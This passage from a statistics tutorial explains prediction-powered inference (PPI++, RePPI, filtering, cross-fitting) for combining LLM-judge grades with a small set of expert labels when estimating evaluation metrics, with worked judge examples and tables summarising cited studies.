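The minimum slope required of the predictions rises with r. It is about 0.5 when unlabelled items are plentiful, 0.75 when there are twice as many unlabelled items as labelled ones, and 1 when the two sets are the same size. In the chatbot example, matching the width of the interval from the 200 expert grades alone takes at least 535 unlabelled answers with the good judge and 609 with the generous judge. With the poor judge, no number of unlabelled answers would be enough.

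Even perfect predictions widen the interval if the number of unlabelled items, N, is smaller than the number of labelled items, n. The rectifier is then zero, so the estimate is the average prediction over the N unlabelled items, which is a mean over fewer items than the evaluator had already labelled.

When Angelopoulos and colleagues cut the unlabelled protein data to 1,000 positions, the prediction-powered method needed 869 labels and the classical method 652. This loss is consistent with the formula, under which predictions narrow the interval at 869 labels only if the slope is above 0.93. The size of the loss is less certain, because the classical method ignores the unlabelled data and should have needed the same 799 labels as in their main experiment. When they replaced the boosted tree with linear regression in the deforestation study, the prediction-powered method needed 40 labels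 and the classical method 35.

The deforestation data also show that an interval can go from narrower than the classical one to wider with no change in the predictor. In PPI++, Angelopoulos and colleagues took 1,596 parcels of Amazon land that had both a gold-standard label and a prediction from the boosted tree. They treated n of the parcels as labelled and the rest as unlabelled, and computed 90% intervals over 100 random splits. At small n, the untuned interval was about as narrow as the tuned one. At large n, when few unlabelled parcels remained, the untuned interval was wider than the classical one.

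Each parcel added to the labelled set leaves the unlabelled set, so r rises quickly. The required slope is 0.53 with 100 labelled parcels, 0.67 with 400 and 1 with 798. The same happens when an evaluator keeps sending answers from a fixed pool to experts, so predictions that narrow the untuned interval early in the project may widen it later.

Much of this loss is avoidable. If the evaluator averages the predictions over the whole pool, including the labelled items, the estimate is more precise than the classical one whenever Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y). The slope then only needs to exceed one half, whatever the size of the pool. For a mean, averaging this way is equivalent to giving the predictions a weight of 1/(1 + r) instead of 1.

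The pooled version needs its own variance formula. Lee and Kim's simulations pool the items this way, but their interval adds Var(f)/N to Var(Y − f)/n as though the two averages used different items. Their formula agrees with the pooled one when the predictor is well calibrated. For the step function in the second design, with 250 of the 500 items labelled, they report an interval 24% longer than the classical one and coverage of 97.7%. The estimate's root mean squared error was only 6% larger than the classical estimate's, so most of the extra length came from the formula. With 50 labels the two formulas differ much less, and most of the widening in the earlier table reflects a larger error in the estimate.

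### Why accuracy is the wrong test

Choosing a judge by how often it agrees with experts, as evaluators often do, can mislead badly when the behaviour of interest is rare. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 2% of conversations, and Y is 1 for a harmful conversation. A judge catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 conversations, it would flag 180 of the 200 harmful ones and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so it would label 94.9% correctly. Yet with n = 200 and N = 10,000, the untuned interval extends 3.1 percentage points to either side, compared with 1.9 for the classical interval.

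For yes-or-no labels, the difference Y − f is 1 or −1 where the expert and the judge disagree and 0 everywhere else. Its square is therefore 1 on every disagreement, and its variance is

Var(Y − f) = disagreement rate − (average error)²

The judge disagrees with the experts on 5.1% of conversations, and its average error is 4.7 points because it flags 6.7% of conversations and the experts flag 2%. So Var(Y − f) = 0.051 − 0.047² ≈ 0.049, which is about two and a half times the variance of the expert labels, 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. In the original chatbot example, the labels have a variance of 0.21, so the good judge can disagree with the experts on 13% of answers and still help.

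Angelopoulos and colleagues work out the case in which a predictor is equally likely to get a positive and a negative item wrong. Their formula gives these limits on the error rate when unlabelled items are plentiful:

| True rate of the outcome | Highest error rate that still narrows the interval |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 30% or 70% | 22% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 2% |

For rare outcomes, the limit on the judge's error rate is roughly the rate of the outcome. If a behaviour occurs in 2% of conversations, a judge has to be about 98% accurate before the untuned interval is narrower than the classical one. But a judge that never flags a conversation is also 98% accurate, so it would rank higher on accuracy than the judge that catches 90% of the harm, even though its interval is identical to the classical one.

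When the predictions are also yes or no, the slope is the share of flagged items that are truly positive minus the share of unflagged items that are. Here 180 of the 670 flagged conversations are harmful, or 27%, against 0.2% of the unflagged ones, so the slope is 0.27. For a rare behaviour the second share is nearly zero, so the condition for a narrower interval becomes that more than half of the judge's flags must be correct. To meet it while still catching 90% of the harmful conversations, this judge would have to flag fewer than about 1.7% of the harmless ones.

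*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested language-model judges on clinical cases with inserted faults. If 1% of cases contained a fault, 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. If 5% did, 63% would be. By the slope test, using this judge would widen an untuned interval for the fault rate if the true rate were 1% and, given enough unlabelled cases, narrow it if the true rate were 5%.

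Accuracy also doesn't measure the direction of a judge's errors, which affects the width of the corrected interval. For example, two judges might each agree with the experts on 80% of the original chatbot's answers, but one makes only wrong passes while the other makes equal numbers of wrong passes and wrong fails. Without correction, the balanced judge would be the better choice. After correction, the one-sided judge gives the narrower interval, with a half-width of 5.6 points compared with 6.3, because more of its error is average error, which the rectifier removes.

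High agreement also doesn't make it safe to skip the correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examines the common practice of reporting agreement on a small sample and then running significance tests on the judge's scores alone. Higher agreement often went with a higher risk of false positives. One plausible reason is that a consistent judge adds less noise, so a small bias in its scores is more likely to produce a false positive.

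### A check to run on the labelled set

The check needs only the labelled items, so an evaluator can run it before paying a judge to grade thousands of others:

1. Get the judge's grade for each of the n labelled items.
2. Regress the gold-standard labels on the judge's grades and note the slope. For yes-or-no grades, subtract the experts' acceptance rate among the answers the judge fails from their acceptance rate among those it passes.
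3. Compute (1 + n/N)/2 for the number of unlabelled items available.
4. If the slope is larger, the untuned interval should be narrower than the classical one. If it is smaller, the untuned interval should be wider.
5. To see by how much, compute the effective sample size, n × Var(Y)/(Var(Y − f) + r Var(f)), and compare it with n.

Experts accept 91% of the answers the good judge passes and 23% of those it fails. For the poor judge, the rates are 74% and 65%. Even without a formula, that small gap is a warning that the poor judge's predictions may not narrow the interval.

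The slope is an estimate, and with few labels it can easily fall on the wrong side of the threshold. In the rare-harm example, 200 labeled conversations would include only about four harmful ones.

The check must also match the estimand. For a median or a regression coefficient, the gradients replace Y and f. In the earlier median example, the gradient at a candidate of 70 depends on whether a rating is at or below 70. The experts' and the judge's indicators for this have a covariance of 0.17, and the judge's indicator has a variance of 0.24. The slope is therefore 0.71, so the predictions help. The same judge could fail the check at another quantile. Gronsbell and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for a set of regression coefficients, which holds only if every combination of the coefficients gains precision. A predictor can therefore narrow the interval for one coefficient and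 widen it for another.

In a comparison of two AI systems, Y is the difference between the expert's scores for the two systems on the same input, and f is the difference between the judge's scores. A judge that separates easy inputs from hard ones may correlate well with experts on single scores but poorly on these differences. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use the differences to rank automatic metrics for machine translation. For each pair of systems, they square the correlation between the human and automatic score differences, then average over all pairs. The average approximates the share of human grades that a metric saves when the weight is well chosen, and it ranked metrics more consistently than the existing system-level measures of agreement with humans. A metric can rank highly by this measure and still fail the slope test at full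 weight, because squaring discards the sign and correlation does not depend on scale.

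## Weighting the predictions by how informative they are

The untuned estimate moves by the whole gap between the judge's two pass rates, even when most of that gap is chance. PPI++ first multiplies the gap by a weight, λ:

estimate = average of Y over the labelled set + λ × (average of f over the unlabelled set − average of f over the labelled set)

A weight λ of 0 gives the classical estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the untuned one. The choice of a fixed weight affects the estimate's precision but doesn't bias it, because the gap is zero on average and multiplying it by λ doesn't change that.

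In the earlier example of an easy batch, the generous judge passed 82% of the labelled answers and 78% of the rest. Giving the judge's grades full weight would lower the estimate from the experts' 70% to 66%. But the slope for this judge is 0.66, so a batch that is 4 points easier by the judge's grades is only about 2.6 points easier by the experts', and the estimate should fall to about 67.4%.

### Deriving the best weight

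The labelled items contribute Var(Y − λf)/n to the variance and the unlabelled items contribute λ²Var(f)/N. Expanding the first term and writing N as n/r gives

Var(estimate) = [Var(Y) − 2λCov(Y, f) + λ²(1 + r)Var(f)]/n

Plotted against λ, this is a parabola. Its lowest point is where the derivative is zero:

best λ = Cov(Y, f)/((1 + r)Var(f))

The best weight is therefore the slope from regressing labels on predictions, divided by 1 + r. The division lowers the weight when unlabelled items are scarce, because their average is then uncertain too. Putting the best weight back into the variance gives

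Var(estimate) = (Var(Y)/n)(1 − ρ²/(1 + r))

Only the variance of the labels, their correlation with the predictions, and the sizes of the two sets matter now, so predictions on the wrong scale or with the wrong sign do no harm.

The parabola also explains the earlier check on the untuned interval. The variance equals the classical variance at λ = 0 and, by symmetry, again at twice the best weight. Full weight therefore reduces the variance only if the best weight is above one half, meaning the slope exceeds (1 + r)/2. The curve is flat near its lowest point, so a weight 20% too high or too low loses only 4% of the possible reduction in variance, and one 50% off loses 25%.

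The analyst has to estimate the weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate the covariance from the labelled set and the variance of f from the labelled and unlabelled sets combined. They prove that in large samples the tuned interval is never wider than the classical interval or the untuned one, however bad the predictions are. With few labels this guarantee can fail, because the analyst uses the same labels to estimate both the weight and the target quantity.

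Lee and Kim derive the same estimator using regression. The original method models each label as the prediction plus a constant, and estimates the constant. PPI++ also estimates a slope, so the prediction no longer has to be on the same scale as the label.

### What a given correlation is worth

When unlabelled items are plentiful, the tuned estimate is as precise as a classical estimate that uses 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels. The last column gives the corresponding multiple for the untuned estimate, assuming predictions and labels have equal variances.

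| Correlation | Tuned width relative to classical | Effective sample size per label, tuned | Effective sample size per label, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.96 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 5.26 | 5.00 |

Tuning matters most for weak predictions. At a correlation of 0.3, it turns a loss of precision into a small gain, while at 0.9 it adds only about 5% to the effective sample size. Weak predictions still help little after tuning, and even a correlation of 0.5 improves precision only as much as collecting a third more labels would.

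These figures are lower when unlabelled items are scarce. If the two sets are the same size, a correlation of 0.7 multiplies the effective number of labels by 1.32 instead of 1.96. With perfect predictions, the effective sample size is n + N, since each unlabelled item is then as informative as a labelled one.

### The judges again

The tuned results for the earlier examples, each with 200 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled items, are as follows. Half-widths are in percentage points.

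| Judge | Correlation | Best weight | Classical half-width | Untuned half-width | Tuned half-width | Effective sample size, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.69 | 0.67 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 379 |
| Generous | 0.60 | 0.65 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 309 |
| Poor | 0.09 | 0.08 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 202 |
| Rare harm | 0.48 | 0.26 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 257 |

Weighting helps the rare-harm judge most. Its predictions widened the interval by about 60% at full weight, but they narrow it by 12% at the best weight, 0.26. Only 27% of the judge's flags are correct, and this weight in effect counts each flag as about a quarter of a harmful conversation. These figures assume that the evaluator knows the best weight, which is hard to estimate when so few of the labelled conversations are harmful.

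For the poor judge, tuning keeps the predictions from widening the confidence interval but barely narrows it. The evaluator would pay for more than 10,000 judge grades and gain only as much precision as two more expert labels would provide.

### Regression and other estimands

For regression coefficients and other estimands defined by a loss, PPI++ applies the weight to the loss itself. The corrected loss is the average loss on the gold-standard labels, plus λ times the gap between the average loss on the predictions in the unlabelled set and in the labelled set. The procedure is:

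1. Fit the model with any fixed weight from 0 to 1 to get provisional coefficients. A weight of 0 uses the gold-standard labels alone.
2. Compute each item's gradient at those coefficients, once with its label and once with its prediction. Estimate the best weight from their covariance, as for a mean.
3. Find the coefficients that minimise the corrected loss with that weight.
4. Estimate the variance of the corrected gradient, and use the curvature of the loss to convert it into a standard error for each coefficient.
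5. Extend each interval 1.96 standard errors to either side of its coefficient.

This avoids the original method's grid search. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, in large samples and with the predictions at full weight, the faster computation gives the same confidence set as testing every value on an infinitely fine grid, so it loses no precision.

Step 3 is easy when the corrected loss is convex. For linear, logistic and similar regressions, Angelopoulos and colleagues can guarantee convexity only if the weight λ is between 0 and 1. The correction subtracts λ times the labelled set's loss on the predictions, so a weight above 1 can subtract more curvature than the labelled set has. A negative weight makes the unlabelled set's contribution concave.

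If the estimated weight falls below 0 or above 1, the analyst can clip it to the nearer limit, or compute an estimate with an allowed weight and then correct it with one Newton step, which uses the gradient and curvature of the loss at the estimated weight. The two methods gave almost identical results in every simulation except one, where the predictions were negatively correlated with the labels. In that simulation, clipping set the weight to 0 and so ignored the predictions, which the Newton step was able to use. This problem doesn't arise for a mean, because the loss is convex at any weight.

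With several coefficients, PPI++ by default uses the single weight that minimises the sum of their variances. Its guarantee applies to that sum, so the interval for an individual coefficient can still be wider than the classical one. The sum also depends on units, so the variance of a coefficient measured in dollars can dominate that of one measured in years. An analyst who cares about one coefficient can choose the weight that minimises its variance. Later methods give each coefficient its own weight or use a full matrix of weights.

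### How tuning performs in simulations

Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested the weight in their simulation with three levels of noise. They used 10,000 unlabelled items and a varying number of labelled ones, and averaged the widths of 90% intervals over 100 trials. The formulas above give the widths to expect when unlabelled items are plentiful:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Correlation | Best weight | Untuned width relative to classical | Tuned width relative to classical |
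|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.89 |

In the simulations, the tuned interval was about as wide as the untuned one at low noise, close to the classical one at high noise, and much narrower than both at the middle level. The same happened in a linear regression with two coefficients, and in a logistic regression whose predictions were the true labels with 1%, 10% or 20% of them flipped.

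On real data, tuning made no visible difference for the galaxies or the income regression, where giving the predictions full weight was already close to the best choice. In the deforestation and protein studies, the tuned interval was narrower than both the classical and untuned intervals once the labelled set made up much of the data.

### The efficiency bound

A single weight stretches or shrinks every prediction by the same factor. That is not enough if labels rise with predictions along a curve, or if a judge is reliable on some questions and misleading on others. The ideal stand-in for a missing label is its expected value given everything the analyst can use about the item, written E[Y | information]. Replacing f with that value gives a variance of

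[Var(Y) − Var(E[Y | information])/(1 + r)]/n

This is the efficiency bound, the lowest large-sample variance that any regular estimator can reach with the same information. It has the same form as the tuned variance, with ρ² replaced by the share of the labels' variance that the information can explain.

The tuned estimate reaches the bound when the expected label is a straight-line function of the prediction. This is always true when the only information is a judge's pass-or-fail verdict, because a straight line fits any two points. An evaluator who wants an average therefore can't improve on PPI++ in large samples without finer grades or other facts about the items.

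The bound depends on which information the estimator may use. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2025) allows the prediction and the features in the analysis, but not the raw text or image behind the prediction. Using the raw text or image would lower the bound, but learning to predict labels from raw text usually takes far more labels than an evaluator has, which is why evaluators use a pretrained model.

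### Recalibrating the predictions

Ji and colleagues try to reach their bound with a method called RePPI. It uses the labelled set to train a second model that estimates the expected label from the original prediction and the features in the analysis. It then uses that model's output in place of the original prediction.

Suppose a judge awards one, two or three stars equally often, and experts give those answers average scores of 2, 8 and 9 out of 10, respectively. Within each group, the experts' scores have a variance of 4. PPI++ has to treat the steps between consecutive star ratings as equal. With 200 labels and plentiful unlabelled answers, its effective sample size is about 503. Recalibration replaces the stars with 2, 8 and 9, which raises that to about 678. It would not have helped if the average scores had been evenly spaced. For three equally common grades, Ji and colleagues derive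 that the extra reduction in variance is proportional to the square of the difference between the two steps in average score.

A flexible model can fit the noise in its own training labels, so RePPI uses a form of cross-fitting. It splits the labelled set into three parts, then computes provisional coefficients on one, trains the recalibration model on another, and computes the weight and the estimate on the third. It repeats this with the roles rotated and averages the three estimates. Because RePPI still applies a weight, or a matrix of weights when there are several coefficients, a bad recalibration model can't make it less precise than the classical estimate in large samples.

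Ji and colleagues counted the labels needed to reach a given interval width in three regressions. The table shows the results for the narrowest width they tried in each.

| Data | Classical | PPI++ | RePPI | Saving over PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 7,704 | 7,602 | 7,164 | 5.7% |
| Toxic comments | 2,075 | 1,847 | 1,739 | 5.8% |
| Wine ratings | 2,744 | 2,625 | 2,163 | 17.6% |

The X-ray study estimated the coefficient relating age to fluid around the lungs, adjusted for sex and scan angle. The image classifier saw only the X-ray, and recalibration added age, sex and scan angle. In a simplified linear model, the advantage of PPI++ over the classical estimate shrinks to zero as the omitted features become more important, while RePPI keeps its full advantage. The saving in labels at other interval widths was between 4% and 6%. At the widest, the published table lists fewer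 labels for the classical method (3,955) than for either alternative. This looks like an error, since the classical figure at the narrowest width implies about 4,560.

The toxicity classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments but scored comments on news sites. Recalibration again reduced the number of labels needed by 5% to 6% at every width. Untuned intervals needed 2,638 labels to reach a width that the classical method reached with 1,723.

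For the wines, GPT-5.4 nano classified each review into one of five categories from very bad to very good, while the human tasters had scored the wines from 80 to 100. The model rated most reviews good or very good. At the narrowest interval width, PPI++ needed only about 4% fewer labels than the classical method, and RePPI needed 21% fewer. Some of RePPI's savings may come from price and region rather than from better use of the language model's ratings. Its recalibration model also uses those features, which can narrow the interval by themselves if the tasters' scores rise with price along a curve.

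The labelled sets in these experiments had at least 1,000 items. An evaluator with 200 expert grades would have about 67 to train the recalibration model on, which is probably too few to fit anything more flexible than a simple curve.

Wang, Wen and Zou (2025), in *Empirical Likelihood Meets Prediction-Powered Inference*, approach the same bound without choosing λ. They weight the labelled items so that their average prediction matches the average over all items, then apply the ordinary estimator to the weighted labels. If a judge passed 82% of the labelled answers but about 78% of all answers, each passed answer would count for slightly less and each failed one for more. The analyst can also match other functions of the prediction, such as its square, to allow for a curved relationship between prediction and label. In large samples this estimator, like PPI++, is never less precise than the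 classical one. It reaches the bound if the matched functions can be combined to reproduce the expected label.

### Dropping predictions where they mislead

A predictor can be informative and still have zero correlation with the labels. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, construct a case where the prediction is high at both ends of a feature's range and low in the middle, while the label rises steadily with the feature. Predictions and labels are positively correlated in the upper half of the range and negatively correlated in the lower half. These correlations cancel out, so PPI++ sets the weight on the predictions to zero.

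Filtered inference sets the predictions in the lower half to zero and keeps the rest. It does this in both the labelled and the unlabelled set, so the averages still cancel and the estimate stays unbiased. If the label has no noise of its own, the variance falls by up to 16%.

The general rule is to keep a prediction when it and the expected label are both above their averages or both below. Dropping the others lowers the predictions' variance and raises their covariance with the labels. Together, these changes make the filtered estimate strictly more precise than the PPI++ estimate whenever the rule keeps some predictions and drops others, provided the overall covariance isn't negative. The analyst only needs to know which side of its average the expected label is on, which Xu and Sun argue is easier to learn from a small labelled set than the expected label itself.

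Filtering also gains less than the data allow. In one of Xu and Sun's simulations, the items fall into four equally common groups with average labels of −2, −1, 5 and 10, and the labels within each group have a variance of 1. With the worst of the three predictors, PPI++ gains almost nothing, while filtering keeps one group and is equivalent to having about three times as many labels. But replacing the predictions with the four group averages, as recalibration would, is equivalent to having up to 24 times as many. Xu and Sun compare filtering with the classical, untuned and tuned estimates, but not with recalibration.

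Their real example estimates how often people preferred GPT-4-1106-Preview to other chatbots on the LMArena platform, using GPT-5.2 as the judge. People preferred it in 76% of 5,360 comparisons. The judge agreed with them only 72% of the time, so always picking GPT-4 would have matched their choices more often. The correlation between the judge's choices and theirs was only 0.18. By the formula above, using such a judge helps at most as much as adding about 3% more labels. PPI++ improved only marginally on the classical estimate.

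Xu and Sun filtered the judge's grades using classifiers trained to predict, from the text of each comparison, whether the judge would agree with the human. With 100 to 500 labelled comparisons and 1,000 or 2,000 unlabelled ones, filtering gave the lowest average squared error in every setting. They show the sizes of the gains only in charts, and they don't state in the main text how many human labels they used to train the classifiers. If they used more than the 100 to 500 in the labelled set, the results unfairly favour filtering.

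### Using the predictor's whole distribution

Many predictors produce more than a single value. A language model asked to rate an answer from 1 to 5 can give a probability for each rating. Two answers may both have an average predicted rating of 3, one because the model puts nearly all the probability on 3 and the other because it splits the probability evenly between 1 and 5. Experts may grade these answers differently on average, but a method that uses only the average predicted rating treats them the same.

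In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Zhang, Zhang and He (2026) extend RePPI by giving the recalibration model the whole predicted distribution. For ratings, this means the probability of each value. For continuous outcomes, they suggest the average, the standard deviation and a few quantiles. The splitting and weighting are the same as in RePPI, and so is the large-sample guarantee against doing worse than the classical estimate.

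Using the distribution instead of only a single prediction can lower the efficiency bound. For a mean, the bound falls by the variance of the difference between the expected label given the distribution and the expected label given the single prediction, divided by n(1 + r). The bound doesn't fall if the single prediction already contains all the information the distribution has about the label.

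The spread of a distribution can be useful even when it doesn't directly predict the label, because it can indicate how reliable each prediction is. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues kept the overall size of the prediction errors fixed but made half of the predictions more reliable than the rest. Their method's advantage over RePPI grew as the difference in reliability increased, and disappeared when both halves were equally reliable.

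Zhang and colleagues tested their method on three real datasets: the wine reviews, politeness ratings of online requests, and types of forest cover. It gave the shortest intervals at every ratio of labelled to unlabelled items, with coverage close to 95%, but they report the sizes of the gains only in charts. The comparison with RePPI is least fair on the forest data. One version of RePPI received the average of the class numbers, which means little when the classes have no natural order, and the other received only the most likely class. The wine and politeness ratings do have an order, so they are better evidence that a single value leaves out useful information.

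For pass-or-fail grades, the probability of a pass determines the whole distribution, so a judge that reports this probability gives the method everything it can use. A verdict alone leaves out some of that information, so an evaluator can get part of the benefit by recording the judge's probability instead.

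## Working with few gold-standard labels

In large samples, the tuned PPI++ interval is guaranteed to be no wider than the classical one. This guarantee can fail when labels are few, because the same labeled items must be used to estimate both the mean and the weight given to the predictions.

Suppose an evaluator has 20 expert grades and a judge that grades by coin toss. The best weight for the judge's grades is zero. But over 20 answers the judge will agree with the experts somewhat more or less often than in the long run, so the estimated weight will typically be about 0.2 above or below zero. The gap between the judge's two pass rates is due only to chance, but the tuned estimate still moves by about a fifth of it.

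### The cost of estimating the weight

Mani and colleagues worked out this cost exactly for a mean. They assume an unlabelled set so large that the analyst knows the mean and variance of the predictions. They also assume cross-fitting: the analyst splits the labelled set into two halves, uses the weight from each half to form an estimate on the other, and averages the two estimates. The variance then has four terms, whatever the distribution of labels and predictions:

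Var(estimate) = Var(Y)/n − Cov(Y, f)²/(n Var(f)) + D/(n Var(f)) + 2K²/(n² Var(f)²)

The first term is the classical variance. The second is the gain from correlation, which equals ρ² times the classical variance. The third is the loss from estimating the covariance, where D is the average squared error of a covariance estimated from n/2 labels. If D is larger than the squared covariance, using the predictions raises the variance above its classical value.

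The last term arises because the two estimates are slightly correlated. Each half sets the weight for one estimate and supplies the labels for the other, so averaging the estimates removes a little less noise than if they were independent. K is Cov(Y, f²) − 2E[f]Cov(Y, f), which is zero for normally distributed data and grows as the data become more skewed.

The classical variance and the gain shrink in proportion to 1/n, and the other two terms in proportion to 1/n². Large-sample theory drops the 1/n² terms, so it keeps the gain and omits the cost. Applied to the judges from earlier sections with 200 labels, the formula gives these figures, as percentages of the classical variance:

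| Judge | Gain | Loss from estimating the covariance | Link between halves | Resulting variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −48.1 | +1.0 | +0.3 | 53.2 |
| Generous | −36.1 | +1.4 | +0.7 | 66.0 |
| Poor | −0.9 | +1.0 | 0.0 | 100.2 |
| Rare harm | −22.7 | +12.1 | +2.7 | 92.2 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

At this sample size, the gain shrinks only slightly for the good and generous judges, but by about two-thirds for the rare-harm judge. The rare-harm judge's effective sample size is about 217, compared with the 257 computed earlier for an evaluator who already knows the best weight. The covariance depends mostly on the harmful conversations, and each half of 100 conversations contains only about two of them.

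### How high the correlation must be

For normally distributed labels and predictions, the tuned estimate has a lower variance than the classical one only if the absolute correlation between labels and predictions exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 1/√(n − 2) when the analyst uses all n labels both to tune the estimate and to compute it, and 1/√(n/2 − 2) with cross-fitting.

| Labels | Minimum correlation, no splitting | Minimum correlation, cross-fitting |
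|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The poor judge has a correlation of 0.09. By the same formula, it needs at least 119 labels to reduce the variance without splitting and 238 with cross-fitting, so 200 labels are enough only without splitting. The difference hardly matters at 200 labels, because the variance changes by less than half a percent either way. With 20 labels, the poor judge would raise the variance by about 4% without splitting and 10% with cross-fitting.

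For any distribution, useless predictions raise the variance of the cross-fitted estimate by a factor of 1 + 2/(n − 2). The increase is 11% with 20 labels and 1% with 200. An 11% increase makes the true standard error about 5% larger. Giving full weight to useless predictions that vary as much as the labels would make the standard error 41% larger, so tuning still avoids most of that increase.

The thresholds are too low for yes-or-no labels, especially when one answer is rare. Mani and colleagues tested the tuned estimate on the AlphaFold protein data, where the correlation is 0.81. The normal-distribution rule implies that predictions should help from 4 labels without splitting and from 8 with cross-fitting, but in the experiment they helped from 10 and 20, respectively. For the rare-harm judge, whose correlation is 0.48, the rule gives a threshold of only about 13 labels with cross-fitting,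 while the exact formula gives 132.

The same problem arises for regression coefficients, because PPI++ improves them by reducing the variance of an average gradient. Mani and colleagues don't give an exact threshold for coefficients, because the step from the gradient to the coefficient is harder to analyse in small samples. Planning formulas that rely on large-sample theory can also be less accurate with very few labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that its formulas match simulations closely except with fewer than 20 labels.

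### A narrower interval around a worse estimate

The figures above describe the true error of the estimate. An evaluator sees only the reported width, which can be misleading. The usual calculation treats the estimated weight as though the analyst had fixed it in advance. Without sample splitting, and with plentiful unlabelled items, the reported variance is then

(estimated Var(Y) − (estimated covariance)²/Var(f))/n

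The second term is a square, so it reduces the reported variance even if the estimated covariance is pure noise. The interval is therefore narrower than the classical one in every sample, except in the rare case that the estimated covariance is exactly zero. With normally distributed data, 20 labels and useless predictions, the true variance is about 5% above the classical variance, while the reported variance averages about 5% below it. An evaluator therefore cannot use the two reported widths to determine whether the predictions helped.

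A second common calculation uses the spread of Y − λf in the labelled set. It also gives a narrower interval than the classical one, unless the variance of the predictions in that set happens to be more than twice their true variance.

Strong predictions make the understatement of variance worse. With normally distributed data, 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the formulas imply that the reported variance averages 60% of the true variance. A nominal 95% interval based on a variance that low would contain the true value about 87% of the time.

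The AlphaFold test gave the same figure, although its labels are yes-or-no. Mani and colleagues drew 50,000 random samples, treated the mean of the full dataset as the truth, and counted how often each interval contained it. With 20 labels, the tuned interval without splitting had 87% coverage, lower than the classical and cross-fitted intervals. The predictions made the tuned estimate more accurate than the classical one at this sample size, but the interval made the improvement look larger than it was. When the researchers added noise to lower the correlation to 0.48, both tuned intervals widened. The cross-fitted interval matched the classical one's coverage, but the unsplit interval still fell short.

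Using the same labels for both jobs also biases the estimate, by −K/(n Var(f)). For the rare-harm judge, a sample with unusually many flagged conversations tends to produce a large downward correction and a large weight that magnifies it. A sample with few flags tends to produce an upward correction and a small weight, so the errors don't cancel. With 200 labels, the estimated harm rate averages about 0.12 percentage points below the true rate of 2%. This bias is much smaller than the standard error, so the understated width is usually the more serious problem.

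### Choosing a method before labelling

Because the exact variance depends on the quality of the predictions, Mani and colleagues propose that evaluators state their beliefs about that quality before choosing a method. For yes-or-no grades, three numbers are enough: the share of answers that the judge passes, the share of passed answers that experts would accept, and the share of failed answers that experts would reject. The formulas then show whether the classical, untuned or tuned estimate has the lowest variance for each combination of these numbers and each sample size. The evaluator can plot the results on a map, coloured by which estimate has the lowest variance, and mark the region that seems plausible. In the paper's example, no single estimate has the lowest variance throughout that region with 20 labels, but the tuned estimate does with 50.

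For the good judge, the three numbers are 69%, 91% and 77%. The next table gives the variance relative to the classical estimate for each judge, assuming unlimited unlabelled items and cross-fitting. It also includes a weight fixed at one half, an option that is not on the map.

| Judge | Untuned | Fixed at one half | Tuned, 20 labels | Tuned, 50 labels | Tuned, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
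| Good | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Generous | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Poor | 1.97 | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Rare harm | 2.49 | 0.95 | 2.27 | 1.37 | 0.92 |

With 20 labels, the untuned estimate beats the tuned one for the good and generous judges, because its weight is fixed and doesn't have to be estimated. The tuned estimate becomes the better one at 30 labels for the good judge and 46 for the generous one. For the rare-harm judge, tuning with 20 labels more than doubles the variance.

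With 20 labels, a fixed weight of one half does better than a tuned weight, except with the poor judge. An evaluator who has a weight from an earlier study of a similar system could do better still by fixing that weight in advance, even if it is somewhat inaccurate.

The beliefs have to come from outside the new labelled set, such as from that earlier study. Estimating the three numbers from the same 20 labels would bring back the original problem. Mani and colleagues state that without some assumption about prediction quality, their method can't identify the best choice.

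### Splitting the labels

Cross-fitting removes the bias completely because each weight comes from different items from those it is applied to. In the AlphaFold tests, it also restored coverage to that of the classical interval, whose coverage may itself be below 95% when labels are few.

Splitting the labels makes each weight noisier, because each is estimated from only half of them. In the same tests, the unsplit estimate tended to have lower average squared error. An evaluator who needs only a best guess may therefore prefer not to split, while one who reports an interval should split. Using more than two parts would leave more labels for estimating each weight, but the exact analysis covers only two halves.

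Splitting matters even more if the analyst also trains the predictor on the labelled items. Lee and Kim simulated this with 2,000 items. When the same labels trained the predictor and corrected it, nominal 95% intervals had coverage of only 78.6% with 200 labels and 92.9% with 600. Cross-fitting the predictor, or correcting the variance formula, brought coverage close to 95%, though it fell slightly short with 200 labels.

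### Shrinking or reshaping the correction

Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, start from the fact that the best weight is essentially a regression slope. Ordinary regression slopes are unstable in small samples, so Eyre and Madras adapt two standard methods for stabilising them.

The first, Ridge-PPI, adds a positive constant to Var(f) in the denominator of the weight, which pulls the weight towards zero. The constant is chosen by cross-validation on the labelled set. The second, Sigmoid-PPI, replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve fitted to the labels, which suits outcomes that can only be 0 or 1.

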